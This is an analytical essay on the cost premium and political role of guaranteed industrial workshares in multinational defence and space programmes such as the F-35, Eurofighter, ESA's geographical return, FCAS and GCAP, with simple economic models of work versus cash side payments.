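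Leaving out the cost of the plant would have been sensible for the decision Japan faced in 2019, because the money had already been spent. But a government deciding whether to build such a plant should count it. If Nagoya also assembles the 63 further aircraft of the same version that Japan has ordered, the plant adds about $10 million to the cost of each aircraft, or 11 per cent of the price. That is a better guide for such a government than the ministry's tiny saving.

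Japan also got less from the plant than it had hoped. The United States withheld some sensitive technology during assembly, and Japanese firms complained that their part in production was smaller than they had envisioned.

Italy paid for a larger site at Cameri, where the defence company Leonardo assembles aircraft, builds wings and maintains F-35s for the region. By the middle of 2025 it had spent €1.31 billion on the complex, according to the Italian Court of Auditors' findings in Startmag's *What the F-35 Program Really Costs Italy*. That is about €11 million for each of the 115 aircraft Italy now plans to buy. The true premium for assembly should be smaller, because Cameri also sells wings to the programme, assembles Dutch aircraft and repairs jets. But the €1.31 billion covers only setting up the site, so it leaves out any extra cost per hour of work there compared with Texas.

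The Cameri assembly line could deliver two aircraft a month, enough to assemble Italy's whole order in less than five years, according to *Italy opens F-35 assembly line as political opposition grows*. But Italy cut its order from 131 aircraft to 90, the Dutch cut theirs, and an earlier audit found the line underused, according to Defense News' *Italy’s audit court gives F-35 cautious approval* (2017). About 1,600 people were working on the programme then, although the authorities had forecast between 3,586 and 6,395. By the end of 2024 the number had risen to 3,861, near the bottom of the forecast range.

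The court considered the technological return from Cameri marginal, because assembling wings and aircraft teaches mechanical skills, while the advanced parts of the F-35 are systems such as radar and sensors. Italian firms had contracts worth $7.4 billion by mid-2025, 23 per cent below the forecast for that date. The court attributed much of the shortfall to Italy's cut in its own order. The premium looked acceptable when Italy planned to buy 131 aircraft, but it became harder to justify at 90 because the buildings cost the same.

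### What auditors and case studies add

National auditors have examined several of these programmes, but they usually ask whether a project overran its budget and seldom what it would have cost without workshares. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2011 that the cost of developing and producing Typhoon, the British name for the Eurofighter, had risen by about a fifth, and that Britain was getting 160 aircraft instead of 232. Each aircraft therefore cost about 75 per cent more than planned. This increase doesn't measure the cost of collaboration, let alone of workshares, because Britain chose to buy fewer aircraft, which spread the fixed cost of development over a smaller number.

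France's Court of Accounts warned in 2019 that Europe's new rocket, Ariane 6, was not a lasting answer to its competitors. That warning supports Mario Draghi's criticism of Europe's launchers. But Ariane's main competitor, SpaceX, reuses the first stage of its rockets and launches far more often, so a price difference between the two can't show what geographical return costs. Measuring that cost would require knowing what Ariane's suppliers would charge if the prime contractor could choose them freely.

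The CSIS study tried to identify what makes joint programmes succeed. Hunter and colleagues chose six, including the F-35, the M777 and the A400M, a European military transport aircraft. They interviewed people from government and industry and had them rate the programmes on features such as flexibility, commitment and the distribution of work. All six were international, so the study relies on earlier research and the interviewees' experience to compare them with domestic programmes, and it does not estimate a cost premium.

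Hunter and colleagues give reasons to be careful about blaming politics for higher costs. Earlier research had suggested that decisions made for diplomatic reasons lead to higher costs than decisions made for military ones, but in the six cases they studied, the relationship "was not so straightforward in practice". They also point out that when a partner leaves, costs rise for those who remain. If guaranteed work keeps a partner in, it may therefore prevent a cost that no estimate of the premium includes.

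In 1994, when the Pentagon was planning what became the F-35, an American advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, advised against involving foreign countries in developing the fighter except in a limited way. According to Di Domenico, the panel noted that joint development had often led only to "expense and bad feelings". The Pentagon brought in partners anyway but did not fix their workshares, which Di Domenico calls by far the most acrimonious part of joint programmes.

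### How guaranteed work raises costs

The Eurofighter programme duplicated final assembly. The four countries divided the airframe, with Britain building the front fuselage and Germany the centre, but each assembled its own aircraft. On the learning curve that Rich and colleagues used for the F-16, four equal assembly lines would need about 78 per cent more hours than a single line, again assuming that no line learns from another. This is the most visible kind of duplication, but it need not be the most expensive, because final assembly can be a small part of the work. At Airbus it took only 4 per cent of the hours. If the same were true of a fighter, the extra lines would add about 3 per cent to the total hours, and the programme would also have to pay for four sets of buildings and equipment. The share is probably higher for a fighter, which would make the increase larger.

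The wings are a less conspicuous example. Italy builds the left wing and Spain the right. On the same curve, two factories building one side each need about a third more hours than one factory building both, if the sides are similar enough for workers to apply their experience from one to the other. Subcontractors face national constraints too. Matthews and Al-Saadi, in *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain*, write that political constraints make the supply chain potentially inefficient, although specialised suppliers are supposed to be one of the benefits of collaboration.

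The A400M shows the risk of choosing a supplier for its nationality. In 2003 Airbus leaned towards a proposal from Pratt & Whitney Canada for the aircraft's engine. European governments wanted a European engine, and the contract went to a consortium of British, French, German and Spanish companies that had to develop a very powerful new turboprop. Problems with the engine's control software helped delay the first flight by almost two years, to December 2009. The customers later agreed to provide another €3.5 billion to keep the programme going.

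It is impossible to say how much of that sum was due to the choice of engine. The Canadian engine also still had to be developed, and might have been delayed too. Airbus had accepted a fixed price and an ambitious timetable for the whole aircraft, and it had trouble with more than the engine. But the governments had stopped Airbus from choosing its most important supplier while still holding it responsible for the result, and a prime contractor in that position can easily blame them when it asks for more money.

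The seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, want to learn how to build the machine as well as use it. They are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They contribute mostly in kind, by having their own industries manufacture components. Six of the seven produced superconducting cable for one set of magnets. Europe and South Korea split the manufacture of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel.

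A single supplier could probably have made all the cable for less, but five members would then have learned nothing about making it. Learning was part of what the members were paying for, so the extra cost was not all waste. The vessel was a more serious problem. Its sectors have to fit together very precisely, and some arrived with edges that deviated from the design and needed repair before welding. The member that supplies a faulty component may pay to repair it, but the other members pay for the delay to the rest of the project.

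In-kind contributions also hide the premium. ITER credits each member with an agreed value for a component, whatever the member spends on it. If a Japanese magnet costs twice its credited value, the difference appears in Japan's budget, not ITER's. The members can therefore know exactly what share each has contributed even if nobody knows the machine's total cost.

### Ordering aircraft to win work

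Di Domenico explains that the Eurofighter partners divided the work in proportion to the number of aircraft each planned to buy. This gives every government a reason to overstate its planned purchases. Suppose four countries each plan to buy 150 aircraft, but one announces 200 instead. Its share of the work rises from 25 per cent to nearly 31 per cent. Once its factories are running, it can say that it needs only 150, and the other three have to decide whether to abandon the agreed division of work.

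Something like this happened with Germany. It originally planned to buy 250 Eurofighters but cut that to 140 after the Cold War, which would have entitled it to about 24 per cent of the work. It did not want to give up so much, and in 1996 the partners settled on 180 aircraft and 29 per cent of the work. Germany later declined to take the last 37 aircraft. It may have meant to buy all 180 in 1996, but it had a reason to say so either way, because a larger order justified a larger share of the work.

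Inflated orders make the aircraft more expensive for everyone, because companies build factories for the number announced and then spread the cost over the number delivered. The four Eurofighter countries at first planned to buy 765 aircraft. By December 2022 they had ordered 531, and foreign customers another 151, according to *The Eurofighter Consortium's Development of the Typhoon Fighter Aircraft* (Warren, 2022). Much of the shortfall was a response to the end of the Cold War, so the workshare rule can't be the only cause.

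ESA is less exposed to this problem because it allocates work according to the money governments contribute, which they are obliged to pay. A joint programme that divides work by future purchases could get some of the same protection by charging a government for orders it cancels, or by moving work away from it. Moving work is the weaker remedy, because relocating a fuselage factory would cost the other partners more than forgiving the cancellation.

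### Comparing the estimates

The figures below for the F-16 and for Japan's F-35s come closest to isolating the cost of guaranteed work, because the design stayed the same wherever the work was done. The F-16 figures still include American contractors' administrative charges, which a different contract might have avoided. The square-root rule covers collaboration as a whole and applies only to development, whereas the 34 per cent for the F-16 is for buying the aircraft. Comparing that 34 per cent with the rule's 100 per cent therefore does not show that workshares cause a third of the extra cost of collaboration.

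| Source | Method | Premium | What the figure includes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hartley's square-root rule, four equal partners** | Rule of thumb | 100% of the solo development cost | Every inefficiency of joint development | Collaboration as a whole |
| **Rich and colleagues, European F-16 buyers** | Contract prices against a calculated direct purchase | 34%, or 52% if the figure is a saving | Two extra assembly lines, duplicated parts production, less competitive suppliers, American administrative charges | Mostly guaranteed work |
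| **Rich and colleagues, first 650 US Air Force F-16s** | Two official estimates against an all-American programme with no European sale | 4–5% | Dearer European parts, less the savings from longer American production runs | Guaranteed work, net of the benefits of the sale |
| **Rich and colleagues, 738 further US Air Force F-16s** | Calculated cost with and without European suppliers | About 9% | European parts on the original terms, with no new European order | Guaranteed work |
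| **Japanese procurement agency source, F-35, 2018** | Local assembly against import | Over $30m per aircraft, about a third | Final assembly, and possibly the plant | Guaranteed local assembly |
| **Japanese defence ministry, F-35, 2019** | Local assembly against import, after improvements | Slightly below zero | Final assembly, and possibly not the plant | Guaranteed local assembly |
| **Italian Court of Auditors, F-35, mid-2025** | Public spending on the Cameri site | No premium calculated; €1.31bn spent | Facilities for assembly, wings and regional maintenance | The gross cost of a national site |

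## Does guaranteed work bring members in and keep them?

A cost premium of a third may be worth paying if the partners would not have joined without guaranteed work. ESA's defenders say its members would have stayed away. Eurospace describes geographical return as the guarantee behind public funding of Europe's space industry, and finds it hard to imagine what could replace that money if the rule disappeared.

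At a conference in Bremen in November 2023, Marco Fuchs, who runs the German satellite maker OHB, predicted that commitments would fall sharply if ESA abolished the rule, SpaceNews reported. He said he had not seen any government spend substantial money without knowing whether it would get something back. Walther Pelzer, the head of the German Space Agency, thought abolishing the rule would be the best way to "crash ESA". Pelzer's opinion probably deserves more weight, because he speaks for ESA's largest contributor, while Fuchs's company depends partly on ESA contracts. Both predictions are untested, because ESA has never abolished the rule.

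Fuchs's observation about governments also supports ESA's system less than his prediction does. A government may insist on knowing what its firms will receive without needing ESA's formula, minimum coefficients and audits, since an agreement that names a factory might satisfy it just as well.

The critics at the conference did not want to abolish the rule either. Philippe Baptiste, then head of the French space agency, wanted to drop part of it for the Ariane 6 rocket once the rocket was in regular use. He complained that some subcontractors had raised their prices by almost 60 per cent after the first 15 rockets. Pierre Godart, who ran the German arm of the rocket's manufacturer, said he had no chance of replacing those subcontractors. So even if the guarantee keeps governments in ESA, it also keeps their suppliers in a programme after those suppliers have become expensive.

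### Record contributions under the same rule

ESA's members pledged €16.9 billion at their ministerial council in 2022 and €22.3 billion in November 2025. ESA puts the increase at 17 per cent after inflation.

| | Pledged in 2022 | Pledged in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | €3.48bn | €5.07bn | +46% |
| **France** | €3.14bn | €3.60bn | +15% |
| **Italy** | €3.06bn | €3.46bn | +13% |
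| **Spain** | €0.92bn | €1.85bn | +101% |
| **Britain** | €1.88bn | €1.71bn | −9% |
| **All contributors** | €16.9bn | €22.3bn | +31% |

The figures for the four largest contributors come from Payload's *ESA secures record funding levels at 2025 council of ministers*, and the British ones from European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25*.

This growth is consistent with Eurospace's argument but is weak evidence for it. Geographical return applied in both years, so it can't explain why governments pledged so much more in the second. ESA's Director General, Josef Aschbacher, said ministers typically fund 90 to 93 per cent of what the agency proposes. In 2025 they funded nearly all of it under the same rule. Science|Business' *ESA members agree €22 billion three-year budget* links the increase to the war in Ukraine and to launcher delays that had left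 Europe relying on foreign rockets. Germany and Spain accounted for nearly half of the increase.

France and Italy don't fit the argument well. Baptiste told the 2025 council that Europe had to shed its naivety about geographical return, according to isstracker.pl's *Diverging priorities shape opening day of ESA Ministerial 2025*, which describes Italy as investing in ESA to extract as much return as possible. Yet France raised its pledge by slightly more than Italy did. If attachment to the rule determined how much governments paid, we would expect Italy to have raised its pledge by more, though two countries are too few to show much.

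The European Launcher Challenge raised about twice what ESA had expected, even though ESA had exempted it from geographical return. This is weak evidence that governments will pay without a guarantee, because ESA chose the five companies first and then asked each one's host country whether it would contribute, as European Spaceflight's *Over €900 Million Committed to European Launcher Challenge* explains. A German minister therefore knew which German company would get the money, which ministers usually don't know in advance under geographical return.

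When Orbex, one of the five, went into administration, €34.9 million of pledges were left without a recipient. Most of that money was British, and Denmark had pledged €8 million. isstracker.pl's *Some European Launcher Challenge funding remains in limbo* reports that another €104.6 million, almost all British, had no recipient either, and that the British delegation was "reflecting". Governments seem to want a domestic result they can identify, and may care less about how ESA guarantees it.

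### Britain's deficit and Britain's cut

Britain raised its pledge to ESA after its firms had fallen short of contracts and cut it after they had nearly caught up, the opposite of what we would expect if a poor return drove governments away. Britain had built up a significant deficit by the middle of 2020, according to the UK Space Agency's *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* (2025), a study by RAND Europe and Ipsos UK. At the 2022 council it pledged €237 million more than it had in 2019. By the end of 2024 its return coefficient had recovered to 0.99 and the deficit was down to €41 million. Less than a year later, Britain cut its pledge by €172 million, about four times the remaining deficit. Its share of all contributions fell from 11.2 per cent to 7.7 per cent, the largest drop of any country.

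Britain therefore raised its contribution after a poor return and lowered it after a nearly perfect one. Ministers may still have taken the return into account. A joint taskforce set up by the UK Space Agency and ESA started work on reducing the deficit in spring 2022, and the government may have pledged more that November because ESA had agreed to act.

The taskforce mostly helped British organisations bid. ESA gave them advance notice of tenders and free workshops on writing proposals. The UK Space Agency spent €3.4 million extending support for start-ups and €2 million on a research and investment centre. A new data system showed where Britain was falling behind. Britain's coefficient rose gradually after this work began, although the evaluation doesn't separate the effect of these measures from ESA's ordinary efforts to correct shortfalls.

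European Spaceflight's *UK’s ESA Funding Cuts Reflect Tightened Priorities Amid Fiscal Uncertainty* reports that the UK Space Agency blamed the 2025 cut on "the fiscal environment" and said it had prioritised security and commercial programmes. Britain could also spend the money on its own space programme. Between 70 and 75 per cent of the agency's budget was going to ESA, and Britain's National Audit Office had reported calls to spend less through ESA and more nationally. In 2025 the government raised the agency's core budget by 8 per cent, according to the UK Space Agency's *Growth and security at the forefront in UK funding boost*. A ministry that wants contracts for domestic firms can place them itself. For this purpose, a guarantee of proportional return only makes a joint programme roughly as good as national spending, so ESA still has to offer something that Britain could not build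 alone.

### What Britain gets for a pound

RAND Europe and Ipsos estimated that every pound of public money Britain puts into ESA brings £7.49 in direct benefits to the British economy. They worked from 3,306 contracts worth €3.4 billion and interviewed 102 people, most of them contractors or users of ESA's services.

Measuring a contract's effect on a firm requires an estimate of how the firm would have done without it. Few British companies resemble ESA's contractors closely enough for a fair comparison, so the study compared firms that had already won a contract with firms that would win one later. If one firm won its first contract in 2013 and another in 2019, the second firm's performance from 2013 to 2018 shows roughly how the first would have done without its contract. The method works if the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate. If better-managed firms tend to win earlier,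 some of the growth attributed to the contracts would have happened anyway.

Each £1 million of ESA contracts raised a firm's turnover by 8.2 per cent on average (likely range 6.1 to 10.3 per cent), total employment by 3.3 per cent and research employment by 6.1 per cent. Turnover stayed higher for up to 20 years, though few firms have been ESA contractors for that long. The extra research jobs peaked five years after a contract began and had almost disappeared after twelve, so a government that wants skilled work from ESA would need its firms to keep winning contracts.

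These results suggest that ESA contracts are valuable, but they provide little evidence about the effect of guaranteeing them. A firm would presumably grow just as much after winning the same contract in open competition. The comparison also doesn't show what the firms would have done with the same money from a British programme. According to the evaluation, though, very few of the benefits could be achieved outside ESA, because membership gives British firms access to European partners, technology and pooled money. That access would be a good reason to belong to ESA even without geographical return.

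An earlier evaluation, from 2022, put the return at £11.80 per pound, mostly from benefits that spread to other firms over an unspecified period. RAND Europe and Ipsos left most such benefits out, so their estimate is more cautious, but the government still doesn't seem to have acted on it. European Spaceflight calculated that, at a return of £7.49 per pound, the 2025 cut would cost the British economy over £1.1 billion. The finance ministry may have doubted the estimate, or it may have believed it but preferred to save money immediately because many of the benefits would come years later and go to others.

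### Members who came for something else

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, made a weaker promise of work. Under its 1964 agreements, members' firms would receive contracts in proportion to investment only if their price and quality were competitive (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). This must have favoured American companies, which then had a substantial lead in the technology. A country whose firms could not match them had no grounds to complain if it received less than its proportional share.

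For their money, members could also use the satellites, own the ground stations that communicated with them, and earn a return on their capital. They had free access to the inventions and technical data. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get. The United States held about 60 per cent of the votes, though it needed some allied support for important decisions.

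Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Its members' loyalty weakened as they found alternatives. New agreements in 1973 made it easier for them to set up regional satellite systems, and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's telephone business. Developed countries had largely stopped supporting it as a public organisation by the time it was privatised in 2001. Guaranteed contracts might have slowed the loss of support, but they would also have raised Intelsat's costs while it was competing with cheaper cables.

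CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, helps under-served members without guaranteeing them a share of contracts. It normally buys equipment from the lowest bidder that meets its specification. If that bidder comes from a country that already has enough contracts, a firm from an under-served member can take the contract by matching the price, as long as its own bid was within a set margin, traditionally 20 per cent. For example, if the lowest bid is 1 million Swiss francs and a firm from an under-served country has bid 1.15 million, that firm can have the contract for 1 million, so CERN pays no direct premium. However, companies from well-served countries may stop bidding if they often lose after offering the lowest price. CERN's members also want their physicists to have access to very large accelerators, which few of them could afford alone.

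EUMETSAT, which runs Europe's weather satellites, charges its members according to national income and awards contracts by competition, without national quotas. Its members' weather services need the data every day, whoever builds the satellites. But ESA normally develops the first satellite of each new series, and it spends its share of the cost under geographical return rules. EUMETSAT is therefore evidence that governments will pay for an operational service without guaranteed work, but not that they would have paid to develop the satellites on the same terms.

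ESA has less of this kind to offer. Much of its scientific and Earth observation data is available to countries that paid nothing towards the satellite, so contracts and sites are among the few benefits it can reserve for those that pay. At the 2025 council, ESA signed letters of intent to examine a security centre in Poland and an Arctic space centre in Norway. Poland was also among the countries that greatly increased their contributions, although ESA's announcement doesn't make either a condition of the other.

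### Who leads the fighter?

France, Germany and Spain were planning a Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a new fighter that would fly with drones and exchange data with other forces through a network called the combat cloud. In 2019 Airbus and the French company Dassault Aviation agreed that Dassault would lead the fighter and Airbus would lead the drones and the combat cloud. They expected to fly a demonstrator in 2026, but Germany and France dropped the joint fighter that June (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*).

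The companies had quarrelled over management, the division of responsibilities and intellectual property, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. After Spain joined, Airbus represented the industries of two of the three countries, so if each country had an equal say, Airbus could outvote Dassault on an aircraft that Dassault was supposed to lead. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, insisted on effective control of the fighter, while Airbus and German industry objected to having less say in decisions. Both positions were reasonable. A lead company needs to be able to choose a design and enforce it, and Germany, which was helping to pay for the fighter, wanted its industry to be more than a subcontractor.

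A bigger workshare would not necessarily have settled this, because two companies can split the work equally but cannot both have the final decision on the shape of a wing. The original division may also have made matters worse, because the crewed fighter was the most prestigious part of the programme and the part most likely to determine who could build the next fighter.

Speaking to French and German parliamentarians on 9 November 2026, Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the collapse on the companies' failure to agree and said the governments were not responsible. As a minister, he had an obvious interest in saying so. France wanted an aircraft that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons. Germany required neither, and no agreement between the companies could have changed that. Pistorius also admitted that the project had begun with too much ideology and too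 little attention to organisation and contracts, and governments had at least as much control over that as Dassault did.

President Emmanuel Macron confirmed in July that work on the joint aircraft and engine had stopped but that the combat cloud would continue. France is now developing its own fighter. According to finanzen.at's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026), Germany could either join the rival British-Italian-Japanese project or support a new European one led by Airbus. Pistorius wants to decide by the end of March 2027. He says German industry can't build such an aircraft alone but should have a role in whichever project Germany chooses, so Germany still wants the kind of work the joint aircraft was supposed to provide.

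### Three equal partners

Britain, Italy and Japan started the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in 2022. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company own equal shares of Edgewing, which designs the programme's fighter. Edgewing will have a development centre in each country, each specialising in certain parts of the aircraft, according to Report's *Japan-UK-Italy venture to open fighter development center in Japan in 2027* (2026). The Turin centre is already open and will employ specialists from all three countries. Edgewing resembles Airbus after 2001 more than the old Airbus consortium, because the national companies share ownership of the organisation responsible for making the design work.

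Equal ownership doesn't guarantee that members pay on time. *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026) reported that British funding for GCAP came through on the day the programme's cash was due to run out. On 3 July 2026 Britain, Italy and Japan gave Edgewing a £4.6 billion contract, enough to continue design work until the end of 2027, according to 24tv.ua's *Великобритания, Италия и Япония выделили 4,6 миллиарда фунтов на истребитель шестого поколения*. Britain plans to spend £8.6 billion on GCAP over four years, so it seems to have been slow to pay rather than close to leaving.

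GCAP has survived while the joint French-German fighter has not, but equal shares are only one of the differences between them. GCAP's members want to replace their fighters at about the same time, from 2035, and Japan is especially firm about the date because of the threat from China. No member is demanding a naval version. The programme is also still in the design phase, so its members have not yet had to make the decisions about factories, order numbers and assembly lines that caused so much trouble for Airbus and the Eurofighter.

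An equal division also makes it harder to admit anyone else. If Germany joined as a fourth equal partner, each existing member's share would fall from a third to a quarter. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie deschide ușa Germaniei pentru participarea la dezvoltarea unui avion* reports that Britain has invited Germany to join and Italy is open to sharing the costs, but Japan may need more persuading. Pistorius has said German membership would need the partners' consent and could lead to a long revision of contracts that took years to negotiate. Canada became an observer in July 2026. Observer status is much easier to offer because it takes no share of the work away from the founders.

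### Joining, paying and staying

The evidence that guaranteed work brings members in is stronger than the evidence that it keeps them. The European buyers of the F-16 had other aircraft to choose from, and the offer of work was probably decisive. British Aerospace and the British government joined Airbus in 1978, when they were about to lose the work on the wing. In both cases a government could see what it would gain or lose by its decision. Intelsat shows that countries will also join without a firm promise of work if they need the product and can't get it on better terms elsewhere.

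Guaranteed work clearly influences what governments choose to fund. Spain paid for its own part of an Earth observation programme, and Germany paid for German rockets. Whether ESA's total budget depends on the formula is much less clear. Pelzer may be right that abolishing it would be disastrous, so ESA would take a large risk by testing the claim that way. A limited trial, in which governments had to fund the winner of a competition without being able to predict who it would be, would provide better evidence than another record budget.

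The evidence is weakest for the claim that guaranteed work keeps members in. Britain cut its contribution to ESA when its return was almost exactly fair, and Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme despite its work on the aircraft. FCAS offered large industrial roles to both France and Germany, but it broke up because they could not agree on who would be in charge. ESA has an advantage in keeping members that has little to do with its formula for sharing out work. Most of its programmes are optional, so a government that is short of money or unhappy with its contracts can pay less for a few years without leaving. A programme to build a single fighter lacks this flexibility, because a partner that stops paying leaves the others short of money and perhaps of parts for the aircraft.

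## When is work a better side payment than money?

At a return coefficient of 1, no member subsidises another. Leaving aside ESA's own costs, if Sweden pays ESA €100 million and Swedish firms win contracts worth €100 million, Sweden has paid for its own industry's work. The guarantee still makes paying politically easier, because a minister can tell parliament that the money will come back to domestic firms.

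A country receives a net transfer only if its firms get more work than its government pays for, or if its government pays less than membership is worth to it. ESA can do the first for only some members at a time, because a surplus of work for one country means a shortfall for others. The F-35 programme did the second when it waived the American development charge for some partners.

Even when a country wins more in contracts than it contributes, it gains less than the surplus, because its firms have to do the work. According to Eulerpool's *Great Britain Questions ESA Investments*, a confidential UK Space Agency report found that Britain got back 93 pence for each pound it put into ESA between late 2015 and February 2023. Britain's loss on the missing 7 pence of work was only the difference between what that work would have been worth to the country and the value of what its workers did instead,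 perhaps a penny or two. *Strategies to Overcome the Juste Retour Perspective on the EU Budget* similarly calls a country's net balance with the EU a "highly misleading indicator" of what the country gains. Governments that rely on the balance favour programmes that send money home.

### A simple test

Suppose joining a project would cost a government €20 million more than membership is worth to it. The other members could cover this shortfall, *s*, in cash, or they could give the country's firms work they would not otherwise win. Each euro of that work brings the country a local benefit, *b*, on top of what its workers and machines would have produced anyway. It also costs the project a premium, *p*, over doing the work wherever it is cheapest.

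To close the gap, the country needs *s* ÷ *b* euros of work. The project pays a premium of *p* on each of those euros, so closing the gap costs it *p* × *s* ÷ *b* with work and *s* with cash. Work is cheaper when *p* is less than *b*.

With illustrative values of 0.25 for *b* and 0.15 for *p*, the country needs €80 million of work, at a premium of €12 million. The other members save €8 million compared with paying cash. But they have to find work worth four times the gap they want to close, which may be impossible in a small project.

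Moving work to a new place can also delay the project. If the delay costs *d* euros for each euro of work, the total cost becomes (*p* + *d*) × *s* ÷ *b*. When *d* is 0.15, the total is €24 million, and cash is cheaper.

However, governments may find it harder to defend an open payment to another state than a contract with a firm there. If each euro paid openly has an extra political cost of *c* euros, the payment costs *s* × (1 + *c*), and work is cheaper when *p* + *d* is less than *b* × (1 + *c*). In the example with the delay, work becomes cheaper again once *c* exceeds 0.20.

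| Illustrative case, with a shortfall of €20m | Work needed | Cost of using work | Cost of using cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic case: *b* = 0.25, *p* = 0.15** | €80m | €12m | €20m |
| **With delay: *d* = 0.15** | €80m | €24m | €20m |
| **With delay and a political cost of cash: *c* = 0.30** | €80m | €24m | €26m |
| **Basic case, but *b* is only 0.10** | €200m | €30m | €20m |
| **Basic case, but other members lose 0.10 per euro of work moved** | €80m | €20m | €20m |

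The basic test counts only the cost to the project's budget. The last row also counts the local benefit that other members lose if the €80 million of work comes from their firms. At 10 cents per euro of work, they lose €8 million, which cancels the saving. Work is a good side payment only if the country receiving it values it more than the country giving it up, by enough to cover the premium. A country trying to start an aerospace industry might well value it that much.

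Guaranteeing a country's firms work in proportion to its contribution can sometimes cover the shortfall without a net transfer of money. Suppose the hesitant government would contribute €100 million and its firms would win €20 million of contracts in open competition. The guarantee would raise their contracts to €100 million, providing the extra €80 million needed. If the shortfall were €30 million, though, the firms would need €140 million of contracts in total, more than their government contributes.

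Real premiums can be much higher than 0.15. The European F-16 buyers paid a premium of 44 cents per dollar of work, and at that rate work is better than cash only if *b* is above 0.44.

### Why open cash may cost more

Economists have long disagreed about whether politicians would choose the cheaper method. In the Chicago view, competition for votes pushes politicians to help their favoured groups efficiently. In the Virginia view, politicians prefer "sneaky" methods because voters lack information. *On the Form of Transfers to Special Interests* (Coate and Morris, 1995) presents a model in which politicians use sneaky methods even though voters are fully rational.

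The voters in the model don't know whether a proposed project is necessary. They also don't know whether a politician wants what is best for society or only wants to help a special interest. A politician who only wants to help a special interest can give it cash or fund an unnecessary project that benefits it. Voters can see either choice. They can tell from a cash payment that the politician is serving the special interest, but they can't rule out that the project was a good idea. The politician may therefore choose the project even if it costs more.

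A minister in a joint programme has a similar problem. Voters will ask why €20 million went to a foreign treasury, but they may accept a test centre in the same country because it might be the best place to test engines. This is one source of *c*, and it depends on what voters know. If an auditor published the premium paid for the test centre, it would be a less convincing disguise for a side payment.

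Acemoglu and Robinson point out two limits to this explanation in *Inefficient Redistribution* (2001). First, a policy can disguise a side payment only if the policy could sometimes be sensible. Second, the government must be unable to tax the benefit back. Otherwise, a politician who supported the project on its merits could prove it by taxing the people who gained. ESA's 1997 rule for development programmes worked a little like such a tax, because a country's contribution rose with the work its firms won, which would partly cancel a side payment made in work.

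Money can also be disguised, which weakens the case for using work. If a project lowers a hesitant member's contribution by €20 million, no government has to pay another directly. A discount probably does much less political damage than an open payment, although other members may ask for discounts too.

Acemoglu and Robinson's own explanation is that the form of a transfer can affect the recipients' later political influence. Farmers could take a payment that goes only to existing farmers, or a price subsidy that newcomers can also claim. The subsidy wastes more money because it draws people into farming and keeps them there. But governments cannot commit to future policy, so farmers need political influence to keep receiving support. If that influence depends on their numbers, they may prefer the subsidy even though they have to share it.

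Unlike cash paid to the treasury, a factory creates a group of workers, suppliers and local politicians who want their government to keep paying for the joint project. This makes the country a more dependable member, but the project may still have trouble closing the factory long after the country has stopped needing persuasion.

### Why members ask for too much work

A side payment meant for one hesitant member can spread to all members. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981), in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, explain why legislatures fund local projects that are too large. A district receives the benefits of its project but pays only a fraction of the taxes that fund it, so it prefers a larger project than it would if it paid the full cost. Its representative may also count the money spent locally as a benefit, although it is a cost to the country as a whole.

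*A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (Weingast, 1979) uses a simpler model in which every project is worth more than it costs. Each project benefits only one district, all districts share the costs equally, and districts cannot pay each other for support. The other legislators would reject any project proposed alone, so its sponsor has to build a coalition. Funding everyone's project does no harm in this model. The waste appears when legislators can also choose how big the projects are.

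Suppose ten members share a joint project's costs equally and the premium is 15 cents per euro of guaranteed work. A member that asks for another euro of work pays only 1.5 cents of the premium, so it will ask even if the work is worth just 2 cents to it. If all ten members do this, each pays 15 cents in premiums and gets 2 cents of benefit.

The members might all ask for cash too, but then the money would just circulate among them. With work, they would lose the premium. In the earlier example, giving €80 million of guaranteed work to all ten members to bring in the hesitant one would cost €120 million, compared with €20 million in cash for that member alone. ESA's formula limits such demands because a government has to contribute more to claim more work, but it also guarantees work to members that would have joined anyway.

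### Exchanging hostages

A government that pays into a project for ten years has to trust the other members' promise not to take away its work after five. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how companies make such promises believable. They can exchange "hostages", valuable things they would lose by breaking their word. Irreversible, specialised investments often serve as hostages.

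*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) uses a model to show how a hostage can benefit even the party that offers it. Suppose a buyer orders a product whose value to it is equally likely to be anything from zero to €100 million. Before the buyer learns the value, the supplier has to spend €10 million on equipment with no other use. Making the product then costs another €30 million.

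| Illustrative figures for Williamson's model | Buyer can cancel for free | Buyer forfeits €10m if it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| **Price at which the supplier breaks even** | €50m | €40m |
| **Buyer cancels if the product is worth less than** | €50m | €30m |
| **Chance of cancellation** | 50% | 30% |
| **Buyer's average gain** | €12.5m | €14.5m |

Without the forfeit, the buyer sometimes cancels a product that would have been worth more than the €30 million it costs to make. The forfeit limits cancellations to products that would be worth less than that. The buyer gains overall because the supplier bears less risk and can therefore charge a lower price.

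A factory can make either side's commitment to a joint programme more credible. If a partner spends its own money on a plant that can serve only the programme, it will lose that investment if it leaves, so the other members have more reason to trust it to stay. If the other members pay for the plant, they will lose by excluding the partner, so the partner has more reason to believe their promise of future work. A promise of yearly cash payments gives neither assurance, although money paid in advance or held by a third party might. Work can therefore be worth more to a hesitant government than its local benefit suggests.

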